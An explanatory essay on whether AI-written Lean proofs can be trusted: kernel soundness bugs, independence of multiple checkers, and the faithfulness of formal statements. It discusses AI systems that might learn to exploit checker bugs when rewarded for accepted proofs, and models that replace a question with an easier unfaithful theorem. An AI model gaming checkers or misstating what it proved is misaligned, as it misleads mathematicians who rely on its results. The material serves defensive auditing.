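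The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is nested if its definition mentions the type itself inside another type. For example, one can define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees, so "tree" appears inside "list". The kernel checks such a definition by generating a simpler auxiliary type and checking that instead. The outer type can have parameters, such as the type of a list's items. A parameter is phantom if the definition declares it but never uses it in the contents of the type's elements. Phantom parameters disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked whether the arguments in those positions had the right type.

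Lean's elaborator, which translates ordinary source code into the core language, does check these arguments, so ordinary definitions could not trigger the bug. Only a metaprogram, which is Lean code that builds other Lean code, could get a bad declaration to the kernel. The large, untrusted elaborator caught a mistake that the kernel missed, which fits poorly with the de Bruijn criterion, the idea that a small trusted checker makes the rest of the system irrelevant.

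De Moura classes the bug as an implementation error, not a flaw in Lean's theory, so it counts against premise 1 and not premise 2. The developers had a fix within an hour of the report and released it the same day in version 4.32.2. They warned in Lean's release notes (2026) for that version that the bug also worked against Comparator. Comparator relies on Lean's kernel to check proofs, so a careful user who ran it without a second checker would have seen the false proof pass.

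Nanoda checked the arguments that Lean's kernel skipped, but it accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug involving projections, expressions that take one component out of a structure. Each projection records the name of the structure's type, and nanoda didn't verify that name. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. Kumar's proof passed only because he used a version of nanoda that was about a week old.

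Two checkers with unrelated bugs would rarely accept the same false proof by chance. This false proof passed both because the old nanoda accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. According to the extracts from skybrian, Kumar thinks the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

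Lean4lean, the third well-known checker, would not have helped. It had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. Of the three, only the current version of nanoda could have rejected the proof.

### Eight fixes in a month

The first of the summer's fixes came out three days before Kumar published his proof. It fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A finished declaration should not contain a leftover local variable, which is a temporary name that means nothing outside the construction it came from. The kernel checked definitions and theorems for these variables but not opaque declarations, which give a value a name and hide the value from later proofs.

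This bug also bears on premise 3, that the checker examined what the author submitted and nothing else. According to Lean's notes on version 4.32.1 (2026), only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. If the author's code and the kernel share a process, a reader can't be sure that the code hasn't tampered with the kernel's verdict. Comparator keeps the two separate, and this bug did not affect it.

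After the Collatz case, the developers reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (10 August 2026) list twelve changes to it. Five fix soundness bugs, including the two above, and a sixth fixes a possible one. The notes mark only two of these as mattering to users of Comparator. One was the Collatz bug. The other involved `Prop`, the level that propositions belong to, which has special rules. A level's description can contain variables, and the kernel failed to recognize some descriptions that may simplify to `Prop`.

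The bugs that Comparator kept out are mostly of a different kind. In one, the kernel generated names for its auxiliary types but didn't stop an author from using the same names. Another was in the system that divides Lean code into modules. Faults like these can make it unclear which declaration the kernel is checking, which is a problem for premise 3 even when the kernel applies every typing rule correctly.

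Daniel Selsam at OpenAI made three more reports using the company's internal models. One was about how the kernel caches equality results. The kernel constantly has to test whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. The kernel cached the equalities it found in groups, so after confirming that a equals b and that b equals c, it also treated a and c as equal, even where the test itself would have rejected them. The result of a test could therefore depend on which tests came earlier, and nothing checked that the results stayed consistent. This allowed the kernel to accept an inductive type with two incompatible parts. An OpenAI agent wrote two exploits for this bug, and nanoda rejected both.

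Another of Selsam's reports involved proof irrelevance, Lean's rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. The kernel must therefore not allow data to be extracted from a proof. Otherwise one proof could contain the number 2 and another the number 5, and since the proofs are equal, 2 would equal 5. The kernel tests whether it is dealing with a proposition before it allows an extraction. When this test got stuck, it returned "no", and the kernel allowed the extraction when it should have rejected the input. Lean's developers report in their notes on version 4.33.1 (2026) that nanoda accepted the same bogus proof. They believe lean4lean does not have the bug.

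The first fix for this bug was incomplete because another file in the kernel contained its own copy of the faulty test, despite a comment there that the code should use the shared one. The developers had to correct the copy separately.

Selsam's third report described an overflow in Lean's runtime, the software underneath the kernel. The overflow did not affect checkers that don't use that runtime. The developers also dealt with a risk in GMP, a widely used library that the kernel relies on for arithmetic with large numbers. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 contain errors that can make Lean's results wrong in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had used version 6.1.2. One therefore has to trust more code than the kernel's 8,000 lines, even for arithmetic.

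Some of the August changes are precautions. For every inductive type, the kernel generates a recursor, the rule that permits recursion and induction on that type. It now checks these recursors, which it previously accepted without checking. By default, it also no longer computes whole numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes, partly to keep the arithmetic within a range that people have used heavily.

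Eight faults in a month is a lot for a program whose purpose is to be trustworthy. It is hard to infer from this how many remain, because people were looking for faults much harder in the summer of 2026 than before. Lean's notes on version 4.34.0 (2026) point out that all three of Selsam's bugs need a deliberately constructed input. They matter to someone who checks a stranger's proof or a 17-million-line proof by an AI system, but not to a mathematician who only compiles their own work.

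### Fermat's Last Theorem in a screenshot

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a fake proof of the theorem that fits in a screenshot, with the usual blue tick marks. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains how the fake proof relies on a bug outside the kernel.

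Lean has a low-level function that extracts a slice of text. The function exists in two versions: a logical definition, which the kernel reasons about, and compiled code, which runs quickly. The two should always give the same result, but nobody had ensured this for extreme positions. When a slice started extremely far beyond the end of the text, the logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the entire original. A proof that used both versions could conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

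The company found the bug while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. One of Lean's developers proposed a fix for a related memory fault about 90 minutes after the report, and the mismatch itself was fixed five days later. The mismatch had affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

The kernel correctly accepted what followed from the compiled result, which counts as an axiom. For this theorem, the command `#print axioms` lists the three standard axioms and a fourth that records the compiled computation. A check that permits only the standard axioms therefore rejects the proof, though the tick marks don't indicate a problem.

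A second checker would have exposed the error only if it restricted which axioms a proof could use, since every correct checker accepts a valid derivation from an axiom. A proof that exploits a kernel bug, however, can have nothing suspicious in its list of axioms, so a reader has to rely on other checkers to reject it.

### Why independent programs fail together

Hindustan Times gives the usual argument for having several checkers, which is that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. The events of the summer partly support this for Lean's official kernel and nanoda. Nanoda contained the check that was missing in the Collatz case, rejected both exploits of the stored equalities and was immune to the runtime overflow. But its test for propositions had the same bug as the official kernel's, although nanoda was written separately and in a different language.

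Two checkers that each miss one bad proof in 100 will both miss the same bad proof one time in 10,000 only if their errors are unrelated. Checkers that share code don't meet this condition, and checkers whose authors never speak to each other can fail to meet it too.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities worked separately to write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs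 failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict roughly a tenth as many inputs with shared failures.

The students had not copied each other. Parts of the problem were simply harder than others, and different people went wrong in the same places. A little algebra shows how much this matters. For each bad proof, let d be the chance that a newly written checker misses it. The chance that one checker misses a randomly chosen bad proof is the average of d. For two checkers written separately, the chance that both miss it is the average of d², and

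average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d.

The variance is zero only if every bad proof is equally hard to catch. Suppose 2% of bad proofs involve a feature that half of all checkers get wrong, and every checker catches the other 98%. On average, a checker still misses one bad proof in 100, as before, but two checkers both miss the same bad proof in one case in 200, rather than one in 10,000.

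A second checker therefore adds most when it handles the difficult features differently. Writing it in a different programming language helps with compiler errors, but doesn't make nested inductive types any easier to handle. Joachim Breitner's lean-inductive-models does this by translating inductive types into simpler constructions instead of repeating the kernel's complicated treatment of them. It caught both exploits of the stored equalities.

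### Testing 36 checkers at once

Results from the Lean Kernel Arena give a rough idea of how independent Lean's checkers are. In the copy of 28 November 2026, 27 of the 36 entries accept none of the 97 invalid proofs, although some decline a few tests. The other nine wrongly accept between one and six each, 29 in total.

Six of the nine checkers accept the same invalid proof. If these 29 errors were scattered at random over the 97 tests, it would be unusual for even four to fall on the same test. Judging by its name, the test combines proof irrelevance with nested inductive types, which were also behind two of the summer's bugs in the official kernel. The six include two versions each of nanoclo and metalean, so there are four differently named checkers among them.

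Many of the 36 entries are variants of one another. The official kernel appears twice, as a stable release and as a nightly build. Kefir and pestka each have a second version for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers, and tenet exists in C#, Haskell and Java. Counting each group of matching names as one entry leaves 28. The number of independent designs is probably lower, because you can't always tell from a checker's name where its code came from. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, an entry from June, describes that checker as a modified copy of nanoda with an added shortcut that skips some comparisons between proofs.

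A perfect score mainly shows that a checker resists known attacks, because anyone can download nearly all the tests and fix a checker until it passes them. The number of invalid tests grew from 49 in June to 97 in November, partly because the summer's bugs led to new tests. A test named "nested-unused-param" appears to cover the missing check from the Collatz case, and only one of the 36 entries still accepts it.

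Comparing checkers also helps find bugs, because a disagreement between two kernels can reveal a bug that neither would reveal alone. In a June presentation, Lean's developers (2026) gave this as a reason for running the Arena. But a disagreement doesn't show which kernel is wrong. The Arena has a valid test called "navier-stokes-euler", presumably OpenAI's proof from September. Twenty-seven checkers accept it, eight decline it or fail to finish, and lean4lean rejects it.

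lean4lean rejects this 1.5-gigabyte proof, while the official kernel accepts it. The Arena counts the rejection as lean4lean's error. Someone who saw only the two results would have to find out why they differ. It would be better to find the declaration that lean4lean rejects and compare it with the rules by hand than to take a vote among the other checkers, since many of them are related. Such a declaration is usually small, even when the whole proof is large.

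If a user accepts a proof only when every checker accepts it, adding another checker can't make a bad proof more likely to be accepted. The extra checker occasionally rejects a valid proof and takes some computing time, but the time is no longer a serious obstacle. In the Arena's measurements, the official kernel takes about 11 minutes on the Navier–Stokes test, and the fastest checker takes about 16 seconds.

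### An author who can run the checkers too

All these probabilities assume that bad proofs aren't tailored to the checkers' weaknesses. But Lean's checkers are public, so an author can run them too and keep changing a bad proof until it passes. If one bad proof in 10,000 gets past two checkers, an author who makes 10,000 unrelated attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. An author who reads the checkers' source code will need far fewer attempts. The author doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. If a company trains an AI system by rewarding it for every proof that a checker accepts, the system may learn to exploit the checker's bugs.

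Against such an author, whether a single proof can exploit bugs in all the checkers at once matters much more than how rarely each checker makes a mistake. Kumar's proof exploited two unrelated bugs this way. Each additional checker still makes the task harder, because the proof must also exploit a bug in that checker without doing anything the others reject.

Because a stored proof can't change, readers can recheck the same proof later with improved checkers. Kumar's proof passed a week-old version of nanoda but failed the current one. A statement that "two independent checkers accepted the proof" is therefore of limited use without the version numbers, and someone who depends on a theorem should recheck its proof whenever a checker they relied on turns out to have had a soundness bug. A checker written after the proof is especially valuable because the proof's author could not have tested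 against it.

Two specialists in formal methods disagree about whether this will be enough, and have bet on whether a flawed AI-written proof of an important result will survive 48 hours of expert scrutiny. The Collatz proof was easier to doubt than most because it claimed to disprove a famous conjecture. A false proof of something everyone already expects to be true would attract less suspicion. Most mathematicians believe the Riemann Hypothesis, so it makes sense to keep running new checkers on a proof of it even after the existing ones have accepted it.

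## Whether the theorem proved is the theorem meant

A proof can pass every checker and still prove the wrong theorem. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (December 2025) asked other Lean users what requirements a proof of a famous conjecture should meet. One of them, Violeta Hernández, distinguished proofs that trick the software from theorems that are stated wrongly. New checkers help only with the first problem.

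Someone who only wants to know whether an informal claim is true needs a proof of a formal statement that implies it, even if the two don't match exactly. A theorem that covers more cases than the claim is therefore acceptable. Statements that are weaker than the claim or irrelevant to it are the problem, and they also tend to be the easiest to prove.

### Five ways to miss the claim

Each theorem below is correct as Lean and Mathlib understand it, and each could mislead a reader.

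If the hypotheses of a theorem are impossible to satisfy, the theorem is vacuous, meaning it holds only because it applies to nothing.

```
theorem vacuous (x : ℕ) (h : x - 3 < 0) : x = 100 := by omega
```

The author wanted `h` to mean that x is less than 3. But Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, and 2 − 3 is 0 there, so x − 3 is never below 0. No x satisfies `h`, so anything follows from it, including x = 100. A reader can catch this mistake by asking for one example that satisfies all the hypotheses.

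The author may also drop a condition. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that two positive cubes never add up to a third. Without the word "positive", a counterexample takes one line:

```
theorem not_fermat : ∃ a b c : ℕ, a ^ 3 + b ^ 3 = c ^ 3 :=
  ⟨0, 0, 0, by norm_num⟩
```

A dropped condition can make a theorem easier or harder to prove. Here it makes a counterexample trivial to find. If the author had been trying to prove Fermat's theorem, the same omission would have made the statement false, and no correct checker would have accepted a proof. People are therefore more likely to notice a mistake that makes a theorem harder to prove than one that makes it easier.

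A true side-fact can take the place of the claim. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, describes language models that rewrite a question into an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, give an extreme example from a problem whose answer is 129. In slightly fuller form, it reads:

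```
theorem answer : ∃ n : ℕ, n > 125 ∧ n = 129 := ⟨129, by norm_num, rfl⟩
```

This theorem states that 129 exists and is greater than 125. It omits the condition that made 129 the answer. The proof works just as well if 129 is replaced with 130 throughout, so the theorem is no evidence for the answer.

Another possibility is that a definition differs from the usual one. Rute's redefined plus sign was a deliberate case, but Mathlib's ordinary conventions can mislead people without any bad intent:

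```
theorem reciprocal : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib uses 0 where ordinary mathematics has no value. For example, 1/0 = 0 in Mathlib, although no number has the reciprocal 0 in ordinary mathematics. This doesn't lead to a contradiction, because the theorem that x · (1/x) = 1 requires x ≠ 0. Division of natural numbers can also mislead, because it rounds down, so 7/2 = 3. Bourigault and colleagues told their model to use rational or real numbers for any division.

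Finally, the informal problem may have been ambiguous from the start. How many whole numbers are there between 1 and 10?

```
example : (Finset.Icc (1 : ℕ) 10).card = 10 := by simp
example : (Finset.Ioo (1 : ℕ) 10).card = 8 := by simp
```

`Icc` includes both endpoints and `Ioo` excludes both. Each line correctly states one reading of the question, but Lean cannot check which reading the questioner meant.

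### The Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib

A famous conjecture shows how much work a short formal statement can take to read. For complex numbers s with real part greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …. The sum diverges for other values of s, but exactly one complex-differentiable function extends it to every complex number except 1, where the function becomes infinite. This function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann Hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report on the project that put this theory into Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. Written with arrows and with two conditions swapped, which doesn't change its meaning, it reads:

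```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

Each arrow means "implies", so everything between `∀ s : ℂ` and the last arrow is a hypothesis about s. The clauses read as follows:

- `∀ s : ℂ` makes this a claim about every complex number s.
- `riemannZeta s = 0` restricts the claim to zeros of the zeta function.
- `s ≠ 1` leaves out the point where the zeta function has no value.
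- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` leaves out the known zeros. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so n + 1 runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on, which gives −2, −4, −6.
- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion. The real part of s is a real number, so Lean uses real division here. With natural numbers, 1 / 2 would be 0.

The clause `s ≠ 1` is there because of the same convention as 1/0 = 0. Lean's `riemannZeta` has to return something at 1, and what it returns is a by-product of how Mathlib constructs the function. If that value were 0, then s = 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and without the clause the formal statement would be false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. The clause is therefore redundant, but it lets a reader check the statement without knowing this value.

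A reader also has to trust the definitions behind the symbols: the natural, real and complex numbers, the conversions between them, the real part, and above all `riemannZeta`. Mathlib defines the zeta function using an integral of another function and division by a version of the gamma function, rather than as the sum above. This definition is convenient for proofs but hard for a newcomer to recognise.

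A reader can check the result without following that route. Mathlib contains a theorem that `riemannZeta s` equals the usual infinite sum when the real part of s is greater than 1, and another that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, apart from its value at 1, so together the theorems show that `riemannZeta` is the right function. The reader instead has to understand the statements of these theorems, which use complex powers, infinite sums and derivatives. They also depend on Mathlib's conventions. The sum starts at n = 0, and its first term, 1/0^s, is 1/0, which Mathlib defines as 0, so the extra term doesn't change the sum.

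Elliot Glazer remarked in Rute's discussion that people had by then scrutinised this definition thoroughly. The definition also predates any proof written after 2025, so whoever writes one can't have shaped the statement to suit it, as long as they use Mathlib's version unchanged.

Few statements get this much attention. Timothy Chow pointed out in the same discussion that a well-known conjecture is the easier case, and that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a lemma from a preprint matches its Lean version. Even well-known problems often need definitions that Mathlib lacks. Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems written in Lean, had more than 4,000 lines of its own supporting material in December 2025. Yaël Dillies was then working on definitions of planar graphs and random graphs for it, and proving basic theorems about them, like Mathlib's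 two theorems about the zeta function.

### An Erdős problem with three readings

Mathematicians now test AI systems on the hundreds of open problems that Paul Erdős left, some of them only a sentence or two long. Problem 124 on Thomas Bloom's Erdős Problems website is an ambiguous one. It concerns a set of different whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. If we subtract 1 from each base and take the reciprocals, they must add up to at least 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once.

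The answer depends on whether the zeroth power of a base, which is 1, counts as a power.

If it does, the answer is yes, and the proof is short. List all the powers of all the bases in increasing order, and let x be any number on the list. For a base d, let d^m be its first power that is at least x. The smaller powers of d add up to

1 + d + … + d^(m−1) = (d^m − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the reciprocals add up to at least 1. Each number on the list is therefore at most one more than the sum of those before it. That is enough to reach every whole number, for the same reason that weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grams can balance any whole number of grams up to 15.

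If the zeroth power doesn't count, the answer is no, and the proof is even shorter. The bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 satisfy the condition, since 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/8 + 1/11 + 1/14 + 1/17 is about 1.05. All their powers are multiples of 3, and so is every sum of them.

In a third version, which is much harder, the zeroth power doesn't count and the bases have no common factor. Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li conjectured in 1996 that the answer is yes. Erdős also asked the question without any condition on common factors, and Bloom notes on his site that Erdős may have meant either of the first two versions.

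In late 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, on the problem, and it produced a Lean proof of the version in which the zeroth power counts. The proof is correct, and the theorem matches one reading of what Erdős wrote. A Lean check can't establish whether that is the version he meant, and he died in 1996, so nobody can ask him.

### How often statements miss

Even if AI systems mistranslate only a small share of claims into Lean, mistranslations can make up a much larger share of the theorems they prove. Suppose a system writes 100 formal statements, and 10 are unfaithful to the original claims. Five of those 10 are so easy that the system proves them all, and the other five are false, so it can't prove them. It also proves 18 of the 90 faithful statements. Five of its 23 proved theorems, or 22%, are therefore unfaithful.

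Bourigault and colleagues measured this share for one set of AI systems, using 378 school-competition problems with short answers from the MATH-500 collection. One model with 7 billion parameters wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and another of the same size turned the most common answers into Lean statements. Standard tactics proved 314 of these statements. An automatic check classed 73.6% of the proved statements as true and non-trivial. Most of the rest were identities with the same thing on both sides, which the instructions had forbidden.

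One annotator then examined 45 examples by hand. Among the non-trivial statements, all six plain arithmetic identities were faithful, but none of the six involving divisors, existence claims and the like were, because they left out the problem's essential condition. Weighted by how common each kind of statement was, these results gave an estimate that about 43% of the proved statements were faithful.

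The estimate is rough. At 95% confidence, six out of six is compatible with a true rate as low as 54%, and none out of six with a rate as high as 46%. With both rates at these limits, the share of faithful statements could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly 60%. A second annotator might also have judged some cases differently. The models were small by the standards of 2026, so the figure shouldn't be applied to the systems that write million-line proofs. The study does show that a true, non-trivial and correctly proved statement can easily be the wrong one, and that an automatic test for truth and triviality doesn't detect this.

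The same study also compared the proved answers with the correct ones. The best-supported proved answer was right 96% of the time when Lean proofs covered at least three quarters of a problem's sampled solutions, and 20% of the time when they covered less than a quarter, though the 20% comes from only about ten problems. Lean doesn't account for all of the 96%, since choosing the most common answer without any proof was right for 91% of problems.

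*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited 635 proofs published by the developers of two AI provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. The proofs were for problems from miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems that people had already stated in Lean. None of the proofs contained `sorry`, and only 11 relied on Lean's compiler. The developers of a third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, had released no proofs for this benchmark. Their "released proofs" were the original problems with `sorry` still in place.

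To test faithfulness, Yang and colleagues used a program that scores how close each formal statement is in meaning to the informal problem. It flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's items from the test half of the benchmark as misaligned. This is encouragingly close to the rate experts found in an earlier study, within 1.2 percentage points, but the two methods may not have flagged the same items. A score for overall resemblance also seems likely to miss a missing "positive" or a < in place of a ≤. The mistakes it does find are in the benchmark, because the AI systems were given the statements and only had to prove them.

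The 43% figure is for statements written by a small model, while the 15.2% figure is for statements that people wrote and many researchers had used, so the two don't estimate the same thing. The second figure is still well above zero, which suggests that people also find it hard to write faithful statements.

Neither study covers the work for which the question matters most. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), AI-generated Lean code needs certain tests before anyone can draw conclusions from it, and in many cases, including this release, nobody had yet run them systematically. Three of the papers without Lean code were already retracted because of a sign error. An unfaithful statement in a paper with Lean code could go unnoticed for longer, because readers may take the code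 as a reason not to check.

### A faithful theorem with a different proof

The Navier–Stokes result from September 2026 raises the related question of whether a Lean proof confirms the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks. In the first, somebody has already stated the theorem faithfully, and the AI only has to find some Lean proof of it. In the second, the AI has to translate an entire text, including its definitions and every step of its arguments, without changing the meaning. Success at the first task doesn't show that the written proof is correct, because the AI can repair or replace a faulty step. Bastounis et al. found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof.

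This doesn't count against the theorem. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Premise 4 requires only that the statement be faithful. But a mathematician who wants to learn from the paper is worse off, because the Lean code doesn't guarantee the argument they are reading.

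Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a question that no program can answer in all cases. This rules out a future version of Comparator that takes any paper as input and certifies that the Lean statement matches. People or programs may still be able to settle the meaning of a particular theorem, because the result is about handling all possible texts.

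The theorem OpenAI claims to have proved about Navier–Stokes can be compared with an official statement of the problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, published precise alternatives labelled with letters, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. The official text for another of the institute's problems is much less definite.

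### The dispute over Yang–Mills

Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical framework physicists use to describe the forces inside atoms. Its predictions are extremely accurate, but nobody had shown that the full quantum theory exists as a mathematical object. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had done so. The company gave the proof to a committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross, which kept it private during its review.

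To win the Clay prize described in Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, one has to prove that a non-trivial quantum Yang–Mills theory exists on four-dimensional space-time for every compact simple gauge group (the type of symmetry that distinguishes one Yang–Mills theory from another). One also has to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that no state other than the vacuum has an energy below some fixed positive amount. Existence includes proving a list of standard axioms for quantum field theories. The theory's quantum fields also have to correspond to certain expressions from classical Yang–Mills theory and behave at short distances as physicists' calculations predict. But Jaffe and Witten concede that quantum gauge theory in four dimensions doesn't even have a precise definition, so anyone who writes the problem in Lean has to supply one.

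The axioms alone do not identify the theory. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, had already proved in Lean that the free field in four dimensions satisfies one version of them. A free field describes particles that never affect each other. A theorem that "a quantum field theory satisfying the axioms exists" would therefore be true and difficult to prove, but would have nothing to do with Yang–Mills. When Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, criticised the announcement in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a commenter asked, "What if you've accidentally created a free quantum field theory in a complicated way?" The commenter knew of no standard list of tests that would rule this out.

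The committee spent its first weeks on this kind of question. On 3 November, in the second statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), its members reported that they were checking whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. A week later they said they were satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

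OpenAI's theorem concerns only existence and leaves the mass gap open. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the accompanying paper notes that it doesn't prove the infinite-volume limit is unique either. The main objection starts with that limit. Mathematicians usually construct a theory like this by replacing space-time with a grid in a finite box, then making the grid finer and the box larger. If they can show that the approximations stay within bounds, a compactness argument gives them a sequence of approximations that converges, but the argument may not determine the limit. For example, the numbers 1, −1, 1, −1, … stay within bounds, and one can pick a convergent sequence from them, but its limit may be 1 or −1 depending on which numbers one picks.

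Jaffe and Witten anticipated such a proof in a footnote, where they exclude proofs of existence by compactness alone, "unless one also uses other techniques to establish properties of the limit". They give the mass gap and the axioms as examples of these properties. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is excluded because it establishes neither the mass gap nor anything comparable. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), he calls the claim that it solves half of the prize problem simply untrue.

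In the committee's statement of 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They then formulated stronger tests, which the submission passed. By then, a million lines of Lean had been correct for weeks, but the formal theorem still needed strengthening.

Their answer deals with the commenter's worry better than with Woit's. Passing the stronger tests is evidence that the theory is Yang–Mills and not a free field. But the statement of 25 November doesn't mention the footnote, and a theory can be Yang–Mills without meeting the prize's conditions for existence. Both sides could be right, because OpenAI may have constructed the intended theory without completing the existence half of the problem as Jaffe and Witten set it.

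Whether it has completed that half depends on which properties of the limit the theorem includes and on how one reads the footnote's phrase "such as the existence of a mass gap and the axioms". If both are required, solving the existence half would mean solving the other half too, which makes this reading a little strange. If the axioms are enough, a compactness proof that establishes them would qualify. Woit's position is somewhere in between, because he would accept other properties comparable to a mass gap.

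Woit also complains that the committee's assessments mostly compare the Lean code with OpenAI's written claims. That comparison is necessary, but it does not check whether the announcement matches the written claims. OpenAI had also announced a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of elementary particles. Woit objects that the announced theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses. Even a perfect match between that theory's Lean statement and its paper would not answer this objection, because the disagreement is about what to call the result.

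The people who wrote the prize problem have not settled the matter. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone" in remarks that Mint published, but that is not a ruling on the footnote. Jaffe is on the committee, so one of the two people who know what the footnote was for has already examined the proof.

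## Checking the statement: people compared with AI reviewers

When an AI system writes a formal statement, a second AI system can judge whether it is faithful, but that judgment may itself need checking. For proofs, the final check is a kernel, whose rules anyone can read. Two people who disagree about a proof step can look up the rule, but nobody has a comparable list of rules for judging faithfulness.

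*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from algebra, a claim about the map that sends x to the pair (x, 1). The AI-written Lean statement said that the map is injective, meaning it never sends two different elements to the same pair. It did not separately say that the map is a homomorphism, meaning it respects multiplication, because in Mathlib that property comes with the map's type. Two human reviewers rejected the statement and a third accepted it, while both AI judges gave it full marks. The reviewers disagreed about whether a property supplied by a type counts as stated, and no calculation in Lean can settle that.

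Bastounis and colleagues proved that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, conclude that the person responsible for a claim has to choose between its possible readings. If the choice affects whether the claim is true, their system formalizes both readings and leaves the decision to that person. They also hold that agreement between AI systems is never evidence of faithfulness, since two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree. This seems too strong, because agreement between judges that are usually right is some evidence. Its strength depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes, which one can measure.

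### Is the statement short enough to read?

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that people can leave the proof to the kernel and read only the statement, because checking a translation is much cheaper than checking a proof. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's Lean proof has 13 million lines, but one can write the statement in two:

```
theorem fermat (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : n > 2) (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0)
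    (hc : c > 0) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

A reader needs to know about whole numbers, addition and powers, and has to notice that a, b and c are positive. The argument works well here and for more advanced theorems if Mathlib already has the definitions. In July 2026 a mathematician received a 1,076-line AI-written Lean file with a counterexample in algebra and checked it in under five minutes. The theorem's statement used only concepts from Mathlib.

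The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Axiom announced a complete Lean version, with about 43.1 million lines, in October 2026. The theorem takes one sentence in English: every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. To state it in Lean, someone has to define every family and every exception. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 elements, too many to define it by writing out its multiplication table.

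The definitions matter as much as the sentence that uses them. If someone defined "sporadic" as "finite, simple and not in any of the infinite families", the classification could be proved in a few lines, and we would learn nothing from it. A serious project wouldn't do this, but a slightly too broad definition of one sporadic group would also weaken the theorem and be much harder to spot.

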